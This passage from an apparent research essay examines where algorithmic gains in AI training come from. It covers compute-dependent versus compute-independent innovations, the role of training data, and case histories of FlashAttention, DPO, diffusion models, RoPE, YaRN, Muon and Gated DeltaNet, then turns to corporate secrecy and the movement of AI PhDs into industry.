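The result also depends heavily on the starting point. The Transformer accounts for most of the gain when the starting point is an LSTM. If the starting point is an early Transformer, the remaining gain is less than tenfold, and Chinchilla scaling provides almost 60% of it. A starting point before the LSTM would also credit the academic researchers who developed it.

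The weighted count also depends largely on who gets the credit for the Transformer paper. If universities received half the credit for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, for their earlier work on attention and related methods, their share would rise by 36 percentage points. A plain count depends less on a single paper, but it gives too little weight to the most important innovations.

These innovations also helped companies that trained large models much more than groups that trained small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware they expect from Moore's law.

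### Recognising a gain that appears at scale

An innovation that is most useful at a large scale can still be easy to discover at a small one. The Transformer is the clearest example. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used figures from the original paper to estimate how much it improved computing efficiency. The smaller version of the Transformer took 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP to beat the best earlier model on English-to-German translation, which had taken 7.7×10¹⁹, a gain of at least 20-fold. For the larger version, compared with the best earlier English-to-French model, the gain was more than 50-fold. A university group with eight GPUs could hardly have overlooked an improvement of that size.

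Chinchilla scaling was much harder to spot. At 10²⁰ FLOP its estimated gain is only a factor of 1.2, far less than the doubling in speed that Wen and colleagues got by tuning AdamW. A group working at that scale could easily mistake the gain for the effect of better tuning, or miss it because of worse tuning. DeepMind's experiments used a thousand times as much compute. Multi-token prediction was even harder to spot, because it made small models worse in Meta's tests.

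Sanderson and colleagues call an innovation compute-independent if it helps by a similar factor at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it has little effect or even does harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They classify layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention (which relates each token to only some of the others) and multi-query attention as compute-dependent.

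Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, reports in the Epoch AI article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5 on a cut-down version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Multi-query attention gave no gain in training. It saves memory, which matters a great deal on a large model but little on a small one. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

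The evidence for the classification is fairly limited. The team experimented with small models and relied partly on whether developers had used a method in large models, small models or both. The two categories are also rather crude. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, has the same label as the Transformer, which changed the whole field.

In their paper, Sanderson and colleagues classify innovations by where the main benefits appear, and say researchers may often find compute-dependent ones in smaller experiments. Josephson's article goes further, saying that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's estimates support this for Chinchilla scaling but not for the Transformer.

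Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, doubts that discovery depends so much on large runs. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed although the largest runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Barnett's figures fit that reasonably well. Among industry innovations that took a non-negligible amount of computing, the median was about 10²² FLOP. 100 H100s could do that much computing in three days, while eight would need more than a month.

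Extrapolation can work with very little hardware. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older type of GPU. These showed that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows. A small group can test a new idea the same way, by trying it at several sizes and measuring both the gain and how it changes with size. The group then has to assume that the trend will continue, whereas a compute-rich lab can train a larger model to check.

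Even a compute-rich lab can draw wrong conclusions from small experiments. OpenAI based its 2020 scaling advice on experiments at smaller scales than later models used, and researchers have since traced errors in that advice partly to the small size of the models tested. DeepMind corrected it with larger experiments and a more careful count of parameters. This is probably the best example of large-scale testing finding something that small-scale testing had missed.

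Forethought argues that more compute also reduces the skill needed to notice a good idea. Any new method has to beat one that people have spent years tuning. At a scale where the new method is potentially 1,000 times better, even a bad implementation might be 100 times better, so researchers can't miss it. Where it is only 10% better, they need a good implementation, careful tuning and some confidence in the idea. If this is right, small groups can still make such discoveries, but they need better judgement or more luck.

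### How much of the gain comes from better data

All these comparisons concern architectures and training methods, but some researchers think better training data matters more. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to data, because Llama 2 learned mainly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from much more text written or selected to teach the skills that people test. He bases this on experience and offers no detailed measurements.

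Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, a set of web pages linked from Reddit, to the far more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes eight H100s less than an hour, the gain was 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better model recipes.

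This is compatible with the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Every recipe in the test used a Transformer, so the test didn't measure the effect of switching from LSTMs, and the models were too small to benefit much from innovations that need scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same data, so they couldn't have detected gains from better data.

The 12-fold gain may not carry over to leading models. Patel and Han point out that a small model's limited capacity makes it important to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can absorb much more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same pages repeatedly. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps at low compute but eventually does harm as compute grows. Patel and Han also think many architectural changes were valuable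 mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't show.

If data accounts for much of the progress, giving Google 88% of the credit is too generous. The catalogue has only four entries for data and tokenization, two from each sector. One of the academic entries is annealing on high-quality data. The paper behind it also introduced a new set of training text and reported that using this text made training ten times as efficient, a larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues estimate for Chinchilla scaling at 2023 compute levels. Much of the more recent work on data is harder for universities to match. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on simulated environments where models practise tasks.

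## Innovations from universities, independent researchers and open-source groups

Universities account for about a fifth of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, which has no category for independent researchers or open-source groups. The case histories here show how people with little compute found methods that leading models now use, and what happened to those methods afterwards. They are all successes, so they prove that discovery outside compute-rich labs is possible but can't show how common it is. Nobody keeps a list of the ideas that small groups tried and abandoned, or of the good ones that large developers never noticed.

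### FlashAttention

For a text of 1,000 tokens, attention calculates a table of a million scores, one for each pairing of a query with a key. By 2022 many researchers had tried to speed this up by calculating fewer scores, but their methods often ran no faster, and few developers adopted them. Dao, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, argued in *FlashAttention* (2022) that the bottleneck was moving data to and from memory. An Nvidia A100 GPU has at least 40 gigabytes of main memory, plus about 20 megabytes of memory on the chip that is roughly ten times as fast. Standard software wrote the whole table of scores to the slower main memory and then read it back.

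FlashAttention never stores the whole table. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, calculates their scores and adds the result to a running total before it moves to the next block. The softmax function divides each score by a sum over its whole row, so the program keeps two extra numbers for each row, the largest score so far and the sum so far, and rescales the running total whenever they change. The result is the same as with ordinary attention. Training uses the scores a second time, and FlashAttention recalculates them because that is quicker than fetching them from main memory.

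In one test on a medium-sized GPT-2, the method performed 13% more operations but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3. Running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

The training experiments ran on eight A100s. A small GPT-2 took 2.7 days to train, compared with 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron-LM software and 9.5 using a popular Hugging Face library.

FlashAttention doesn't change what a model calculates, so there was little need to test its effect on quality at larger scales. Most of the later work was engineering. Dao and colleagues warned that every new variant of attention would need its own low-level program, which might not work on other chips. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Dao's FlashAttention-2 divided the work better among the parts of a GPU. *FlyWheel* (2026) presents attention programs for Google's TPU chips. Meta used part of FlashAttention to train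 its first LLaMA models less than a year after the FlashAttention paper came out.

### Direct preference optimization

In RLHF, people choose between pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The process requires training several models and generating new answers throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. All six worked at Stanford, and one of them, Stefano Ermon, had also worked on FlashAttention.

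RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest reward without moving too far from its starting point. Researchers already had a formula for this ideal model, and Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the ideal model gives to an answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. Z is very expensive to calculate. But the standard model of human choices depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that needs only the probabilities of the preferred answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂:

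loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training with this loss makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with most weight on the pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimization, or DPO, on models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF, and its summaries and short dialogues were at least as good.

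Meta later used DPO in the post-training of Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Its engineers also tried reinforcement learning, but found that DPO took less compute and worked better. However, they had to exclude formatting tokens from the loss, because these had caused some models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly, and add a term that keeps the preferred answers from becoming less likely. Ai2 used DPO in its OLMo 3 models at the end of 2025.

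### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley took the idea from statistical physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). If a program adds noise to an image in many tiny steps, each step is simple enough for a network to learn to reverse. The team tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs and textures such as tree bark.

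For five years nobody showed that the method could produce high-quality images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, all at Berkeley, did so partly by simplifying the training. Their network sees a noisy image and predicts the noise in it, with the loss

‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where xₜ is the image after t steps of added noise, ε is the noise and ε̂ is the network's prediction. The strict mathematical version also multiplies the loss by a different weight at each step. Leaving out the weights shifted the training towards the noisier, harder images. On a standard set of small photographs, this improved the FID score, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, from 13.5 to 3.2. Few published models had done better.

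Training that model took 10.6 hours on a machine with Google's TPU chips that was about as powerful as eight V100s. One of the models for larger images took nearly 13 days. Google provided the machines through a programme for researchers.

OpenAI then built larger diffusion models, which took between 150 and 1,000 days of V100 time to train. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), most of them at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, objected in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that only a small part of the field had that much computing power. They trained one network to compress images and then ran the diffusion on the compressed versions. If compression shrinks each side of an image eightfold, the diffusion model has 64 times fewer positions to process.

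"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" compared different amounts of image compression on a single A100 GPU. After the same number of training steps, the FID score with eightfold compression was 38 points better than with none, while 32-fold compression lost too much detail. The paper's text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters and scored almost as well as OpenAI's GLIDE, which had 6 billion.

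Stability AI, a start-up, donated the compute for a larger version, Stable Diffusion, which took about 150,000 A100-hours to train and came out in 2022. OpenAI's video generator Sora, announced in 2024, also applies diffusion to compressed data. Diffusion models mainly produce images and video, so a catalogue of language-model techniques would leave out this history.

### Rotary position embedding

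Attention on its own does not account for word order. In 2021, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a small company in Shenzhen, published a solution called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position 10 is rotated three steps further than a key at position 7, and the same is true of positions 110 and 107. The positions of two tokens therefore affect their score only through the distance between them.

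Each pair turns at its own speed. The fastest completes a circle about every six tokens, so it captures small differences in position, while the slowest takes around 60,000 tokens.

Su's team had only modest evidence for RoPE at first. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024) summarises experiments in which RoPE translated better than the original Transformer and learned faster than BERT in pretraining, but clearly beat BERT on only three of six language tasks.

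EleutherAI, an open-source group that began as volunteers on a chat server, ran the first larger tests of RoPE. It built RoPE into two language models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, using compute donated by Google and a cloud company. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-NeoX, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA among the model families that use RoPE. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Huawei, describes RoPE as a core part of modern Transformers for language, images and 3D data, and offers a faster way to calculate it.

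RoPE is easy to misclassify from its publication record or Su's employer. *Neurocomputing*, an academic journal, published the paper only in 2024, after Google and Meta had already trained large models with the method. Because Su worked for a company, a count that separates only industry from academia would group RoPE with Google's inventions.

### From a forum post to YaRN

Models with RoPE fail on texts much longer than those they trained on, because the slowest pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. In 2023 a hobbyist using the name kaiokendev and a team at Meta independently proposed the same remedy, position interpolation. To stretch a model from 2,000 tokens to 16,000, the method divides every position by eight, which keeps the angles within the range used in training. A short round of extra training then adapts the model to the change. However, the division also slows the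 fastest pairs, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish neighbouring tokens. The output deteriorated beyond about an eightfold extension.

Bowen Peng posted an alternative on a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home. His "NTK-aware" method, named after a mathematical theory of neural networks, slows the slowest pairs by the full amount and leaves the fastest almost unchanged. It worked for moderate extensions without extra training. Jeffrey Quesnelle followed on Reddit with a version that adjusts the stretching as the text gets longer. Peng then proposed a more precise rule as a change to Quesnelle's code. For Llama models, the rule leaves pairs unchanged if they turn more than 32 times within the original text length, slows pairs that don't complete one turn by the full amount, and partially slows those in between.

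The YaRN paper combined this rule with a small adjustment to the attention scores, multiplying queries and keys by 0.1 ln(s) + 1, where s is the factor by which the text length grows. For a 16-fold extension, the multiplier is about 1.28. Peng and Quesnelle were by then at Nous Research, a small open-source AI group. One co-author listed EleutherAI and the University of Geneva as affiliations, and another listed none.

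Peng and colleagues extended the context window of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 in 256 A100-hours, and to 128,000 with another 128. The first stage used about 1.7 billion tokens of text, less than 0.1% of what Meta had used for pretraining. At the H100 prices that Denain and Wu assume, all 384 hours would cost roughly $600 to $1,150. The team built the 128,000-token version from the 64,000-token model because they lacked the compute for a separate run. The longer version could use texts of 128,000 tokens, although it was trained on none over 64,000. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 43.8 to 41.7.

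Companies took up the forum versions before the paper appeared. Alibaba used Quesnelle's method in Qwen 7B, and Meta made the same kind of change in Code Llama as in Peng's first post, but gave it another name. Meta used 6,400 A100-hours to extend the smallest Code Llama to about 100,000 tokens, though this isn't a fair test of the method alone because Meta trained on much more text. DeepSeek later used YaRN itself to extend DeepSeek-V3 to 128,000 tokens, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025.

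### Muon

Keller Jordan was working independently when he and several collaborators developed the Muon optimizer in public training-speed contests. Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun all use one machine with eight H100s and train to the same target score on unseen text. The starting recipe took 45 minutes, which costs less than $20 at Denain and Wu's prices, so people without a cluster could test many ideas. The contest also makes it harder for a new method to benefit from a poorly tuned baseline, because anyone who trains faster with the old optimizer can take the record.

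When an ordinary optimizer adjusts a matrix of parameters, a few directions of change usually dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes the changes nearly equal in size. Any matrix of proposed changes can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the sizes, and Muon replaces this product with an approximation of UVᵀ.

Moonshot's first large test of Muon was on a 16-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Training it took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times as much as the contest's starting recipe. When Moonshot's researchers used Muon to fine-tune a public model, it did no better than AdamW, according to *MuonAll*, so small groups that can only afford to adapt other people's models may gain little from it. In still larger training runs, some attention scores grew out of control, so before training Kimi K2, Moonshot added a step that shrinks the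 parameters responsible.

Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, but they only tested models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports tests on Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-V3, which has 30 billion parameters, and on a model with 72 billion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and unlike AdamW it kept improving as the batches got larger. One type of layer in the Nvidia model still trained better with AdamW.

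Muon's extra computation could be an obstacle for the largest models. *Dion* (2025) considers a run the size of Llama 3 405B, where Muon should in theory add only 0.5% to the total computation. But Moonshot's software made many chips repeat the same work, so the real figure would be higher. Companies have adopted Muon anyway. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes it as increasingly common in pretraining, and DeepSeek-V4 is among the recent models that use it.

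### Gated DeltaNet

Developers of some of the largest open-weight models have recently adopted academic work on linear attention. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the text. Linear attention, which researchers in Switzerland and the United States introduced in 2020, stores this information in one fixed-size matrix. Each token adds an entry to the matrix, and after enough tokens the entries become hard to tell apart.

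A learning rule from 1960, the delta rule, reduces the blurring. Before it writes a new entry, the program checks what the matrix already returns for that key and then writes only the correction. Gated DeltaNet combines this with a gate that fades old entries. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) gives the update in this form:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

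S is the matrix, I is the identity matrix, and k and v are the new token's key and value. The numbers β and α are both between 0 and 1, where β sets how strongly to write and α sets how much of the old content to keep. The model reads the matrix by multiplying it by a query.

Nearly all the ideas combined in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) came from universities and public institutes. The Swiss lab behind highway networks applied the delta rule to linear attention in 2021, and Songlin Yang of MIT and colleagues found a way to run it in parallel on GPUs in 2024. The gate came from Mamba-2, a model by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who also worked on FlashAttention. Both were at universities by then. Yang combined these ideas with Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh of Nvidia, and *Gated Delta Networks* reports better results than either Mamba-2 or the version without a gate. The paper counts as a collaboration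 under Epoch AI's rule because it has one academic author and two from industry.

Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which uses a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, in September 2025. Its later Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its layers and ordinary attention in the rest, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). This cuts the memory needed for earlier tokens to about a quarter of what a model with only ordinary attention would use. Models with equal numbers of each layer type wasted memory, and those with seven linear layers for every ordinary one were worse at recalling details. Three teams independently arrived at the three-to-one ratio.

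The new layers needed little computing power to run but were hard to train, and the low-level program for them crashed during at least one team's training. Alibaba's engineers published their own faster programs in April 2026, and *FlashQLA* (2026) covers dividing long texts among many chips. Moonshot developed a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, and Yang and Su, the inventor of RoPE, are both co-authors of its paper. Other researchers have tried to improve the rule itself by separating the erasing of old entries from the writing of new ones, as in *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) and an all-Nvidia team's *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026).

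Linear attention had looked promising long before this. When Dao and colleagues tested it in 2022 on a set of long-text tasks, it ran 2.3 times as fast as ordinary attention with about the same average accuracy. A large developer didn't build it into a leading open-weight model until years later. Some methods may therefore be unused because nobody has yet developed them far enough, which makes it even harder to work out how often small groups succeed.

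### Who finds a method and who makes it work

In the simplest division of labour, a small group invents a method, and a compute-rich lab tests it at scale and fixes its problems. Muon and DPO are good examples. Moonshot confirmed that Muon worked on much larger models, and Meta did the same for DPO. Both labs had to fix problems that the inventors hadn't reported.

The other cases fit less neatly:

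- **RoPE** came from a small company, but an open-source group ran the first larger tests. Hobbyists and small groups also did much of the work to make it handle longer texts.
- **YaRN** worked on a full-sized model from the start. Companies adopted it and its forerunners without having to repair much.
- **FlashAttention** needed new versions for new chips, and its original inventor wrote the next one.
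- **Diffusion models** partly reverse the pattern. A company made them larger and more expensive, and then a university group made them cheaper.
- **Gated DeltaNet** needed a lot of work from companies to train at scale, but two of its three inventors already worked for one.

Whether a small group can test a new method on its own seems to depend on what the method changes. FlashAttention gives the same results as ordinary attention, so a short run on a few GPUs can show that it works. YaRN adapts a model that has already been trained, so anyone with a copy of the model can check the result. Muon and Gated DeltaNet change how a model learns from the beginning, so only a large training run can show whether they still help in a large model. For methods like these, small groups depend on a company willing to risk an expensive run.

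Most of these methods also reduce the computing resources needed. Rombach and colleagues explicitly set out to do this, and DPO, YaRN and FlashAttention all make large reductions. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that groups with little compute have more reason to look for efficiency gains. The pattern could also result from looking only at successes, since a large developer has an obvious reason to adopt a method that saves it money.

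### What small groups borrowed from companies

None of these groups worked in isolation from the companies. YaRN depended on Meta releasing Llama's parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 8×10²² FLOP, or around 190,000 A100-hours at 40% of the chips' top speed. Peng and colleagues extended its context window in 384 A100-hours, about 0.2% as much. Without the open model, they would have had to test their idea on a far smaller one, and it might have attracted less interest.

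The Stanford team behind DPO relied on human preference data and models that others had produced. Collecting thousands of human preferences is slow and expensive, so the team used comparisons that OpenAI had gathered for summaries and Anthropic for dialogues. The largest model it tested was EleutherAI's GPT-J, whose training Google had made possible by donating chips.

Companies also supplied much of the software. FlashAttention started from code in Nvidia's Apex library, and the engineer who wrote that code explained it to Dao and colleagues. YaRN's training used FlashAttention-2 and PyTorch, which Meta originally developed. Yang and a colleague wrote their widely used library for linear attention in Triton, a GPU programming language that OpenAI maintains.

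Several of these projects used donated compute. Google provided TPUs for work at Berkeley, and Stability AI provided a cluster for Stable Diffusion. Research credits for Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also supported FlashAttention, as did grants from US government agencies.

Public computing centres can be an alternative source of computing power. *Complex KDA* (2026), which studied and extended Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, used a university cluster in Freiburg and public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain. It still started from a company's published method, though Moonshot had built that method on university research.

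## Unpublished work and researchers who change employer

Counts of where innovations came from rely on published papers and the employers listed on them. These counts leave out methods that companies keep secret. They also don't show that many researchers trained at a university before moving to the company named on their later papers.

### Publication rules at AI companies

Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. In 2025 a Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The newspaper reported that DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Its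 sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

Some of the unpublished work was embarrassing rather than valuable. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back results in which Google's own models did badly. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the rules save researchers from wasting effort on papers they can't release, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*. The restrictions may therefore affect only a small part of its research, but that part includes the work most relevant to language models.

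Start-ups publish much less. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, and his colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news article about the study, reports that more than half had never led a paper. All 317 together led about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

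These figures overstate the secrecy. The study leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies announce their research. It also leaves out Google and Meta because they are publicly traded. Many unicorns presumably sell products built on other people's models and have no new methods to hide.

AI companies also have little to gain from publishing. In the same article, Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry, contrasts them with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist, calls the Transformer a cautionary tale because Google patented parts of it, but nobody pays Google to use it.

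According to Stanford HAI's AI Index, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models it counted from 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also no longer disclose the number of parameters, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models.

A developer can describe a method without releasing any code. Meta's and DeepSeek's technical reports gave Barnett enough detail to trace 36 innovations. Models that come with neither code nor a detailed report are the main problem for a count of origins.

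Concern about trade secrets now extends to outsiders who test the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what independent evaluators can publish, according to a Reuters report covered in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

### How secrecy distorts the counts

Secret inventions lower industry's measured share of innovations. If a company uses a new method in all its models but never describes it, no catalogue will list it. If a university group later discovers the same method and publishes it, the university gets the credit, which usually goes to whoever published first. Such cases are hard to document, since the company would have to reveal what it had been using and when it started.

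They are plausible, though, because several groups often have the same idea at about the same time. A hobbyist and a team at Meta independently proposed position interpolation in 2023, and three teams separately arrived at the same mix of linear and ordinary attention layers. A six-month embargo could therefore easily change who publishes first.

Secrecy can also hide companies' use of university research. Academics normally publish their methods, but only a company's engineers may know that its models use them. Even open developers can make such links hard to find. Meta's Code Llama used the same kind of change to rotary position embedding that Bowen Peng had posted on Reddit, but Meta gave it a different name. Although Meta's engineers may well have thought of it themselves, anyone searching for uses of Peng's method by name could miss Code Llama.

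These errors don't cancel out, even if they are equally common. Universities account for 7 of the 36 entries in Barnett's catalogue, or 19%. Adding ten secret industry inventions would lower their share to 15%, while adding ten unacknowledged academic ones would raise it to 37%. Industry already has most of the entries, so extra ones make little difference to its share. A company that uses academic work without saying so therefore distorts these shares more than a company that hides an invention of its own.

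Barnett's catalogue probably suffers less from both problems than a similar list for GPT or Claude would, because Meta and DeepSeek disclosed so much.

### Estimating the value of secret methods

If a company has better methods than its competitors, its models should perform better than others trained with the same compute. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT looked for such differences in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted a regression, a formula that divides the differences in scores among several possible causes:

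ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it represents progress shared across the field. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models. The remainder is specific to each model.

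The formula also converts each term into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term, which represents shared progress, rose by 0.692 between the first and last periods. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10 to the power of 0.692/0.79, or about 7.5.

Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance and developer effects explained 14 to 18%. Almost half remained unexplained. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Within a single company, after adjusting for compute and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

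The developer effect includes everything a company's models have in common apart from their compute and release date, so a factor of 60 doesn't mean that Microsoft has the best secret algorithms. Better training data, more careful engineering or greater skill in applying methods that universities published would also raise the effect.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, would raise it too. One of the most efficient models in the data is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at about 10^21.4 FLOP. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of what Llama 2 learned from. The figure excludes the compute that went into the larger model, so Minitron looks far more efficient than it would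 if that compute were included.

The developer effect can also miss real secrets. It stays fixed for the whole period, so if a company discovered a method in 2024 and used it only in its later models, part of the gain would be counted in the remainder. If several companies found the same method and all kept it secret, the gain would count as shared progress.

For the best-performing models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They compared Llama 2 70B, the leading model in the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the leading one in the last. On the scale of the formula, the score rose by 2.5:

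| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Effects specific to each model | −1.3 |

The contributions add up to slightly more than 2.5 because of rounding. Compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than actually occurred, and the developer effect contributed only about a tenth as much as compute. On these figures, company secrets did more to make small models efficient than to improve leading models.

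The estimates are least reliable for the companies with the most to keep secret. OpenAI appears to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error is so large that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 500. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size or how much data it was trained on, so its compute figure is an outsider's guess. If that guess is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9, and other causes would have to explain the difference. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on such guesses and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier. But those 16 included some of the large closed models most relevant to the question.

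The regression also left out ten reasoning models. With them included, compute explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The regression can't show where any method originated, because a technique that every company adopted would count as shared progress whether it came from Stanford or Google.

### Where new PhDs go

Most people who invent machine-learning methods learned to do research at a university, and a growing majority then went to work for companies. The Computing Research Association surveys universities in the United States and Canada each year about where their new AI PhDs found work. The table uses the survey figures published by Stanford HAI. The shares exclude people who were self-employed, unemployed or in the "other" category.

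| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The trend has reversed since 2022. The number of new PhDs going into academia nearly doubled in two years, while the number going into industry hardly changed. Industry's share fell by 12 percentage points in the AI Index's data, although the report's highlights describe it as flat.

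Stanford HAI argues that the reversal challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. The change is large, but companies still hired twice as many new PhDs as universities did in 2024. Some first academic jobs are temporary, so some of these researchers may join companies a few years later. The survey also doesn't measure ability, so it can't show whether companies still hire the most promising graduates.

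PhDs in corporate research can earn up to five times a professor's salary, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). The article describes how Larry Birnbaum, a professor at Northwestern University, was trying to recruit a promising student whom Google was also courting. The student was due to meet Google co-founder Sergey Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai during a visit to the company.

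### What changes after a move to industry

*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, from the Becker Friedman Institute, follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, using publication records linked to US census data on jobs and pay. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019. Moves from universities to companies became more frequent around the time of the Transformer paper, and most of the increase came from young researchers joining large, established firms.

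Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year on average and obtained 530% more patents. Their chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, so most of them presumably still had no patents in a typical year.

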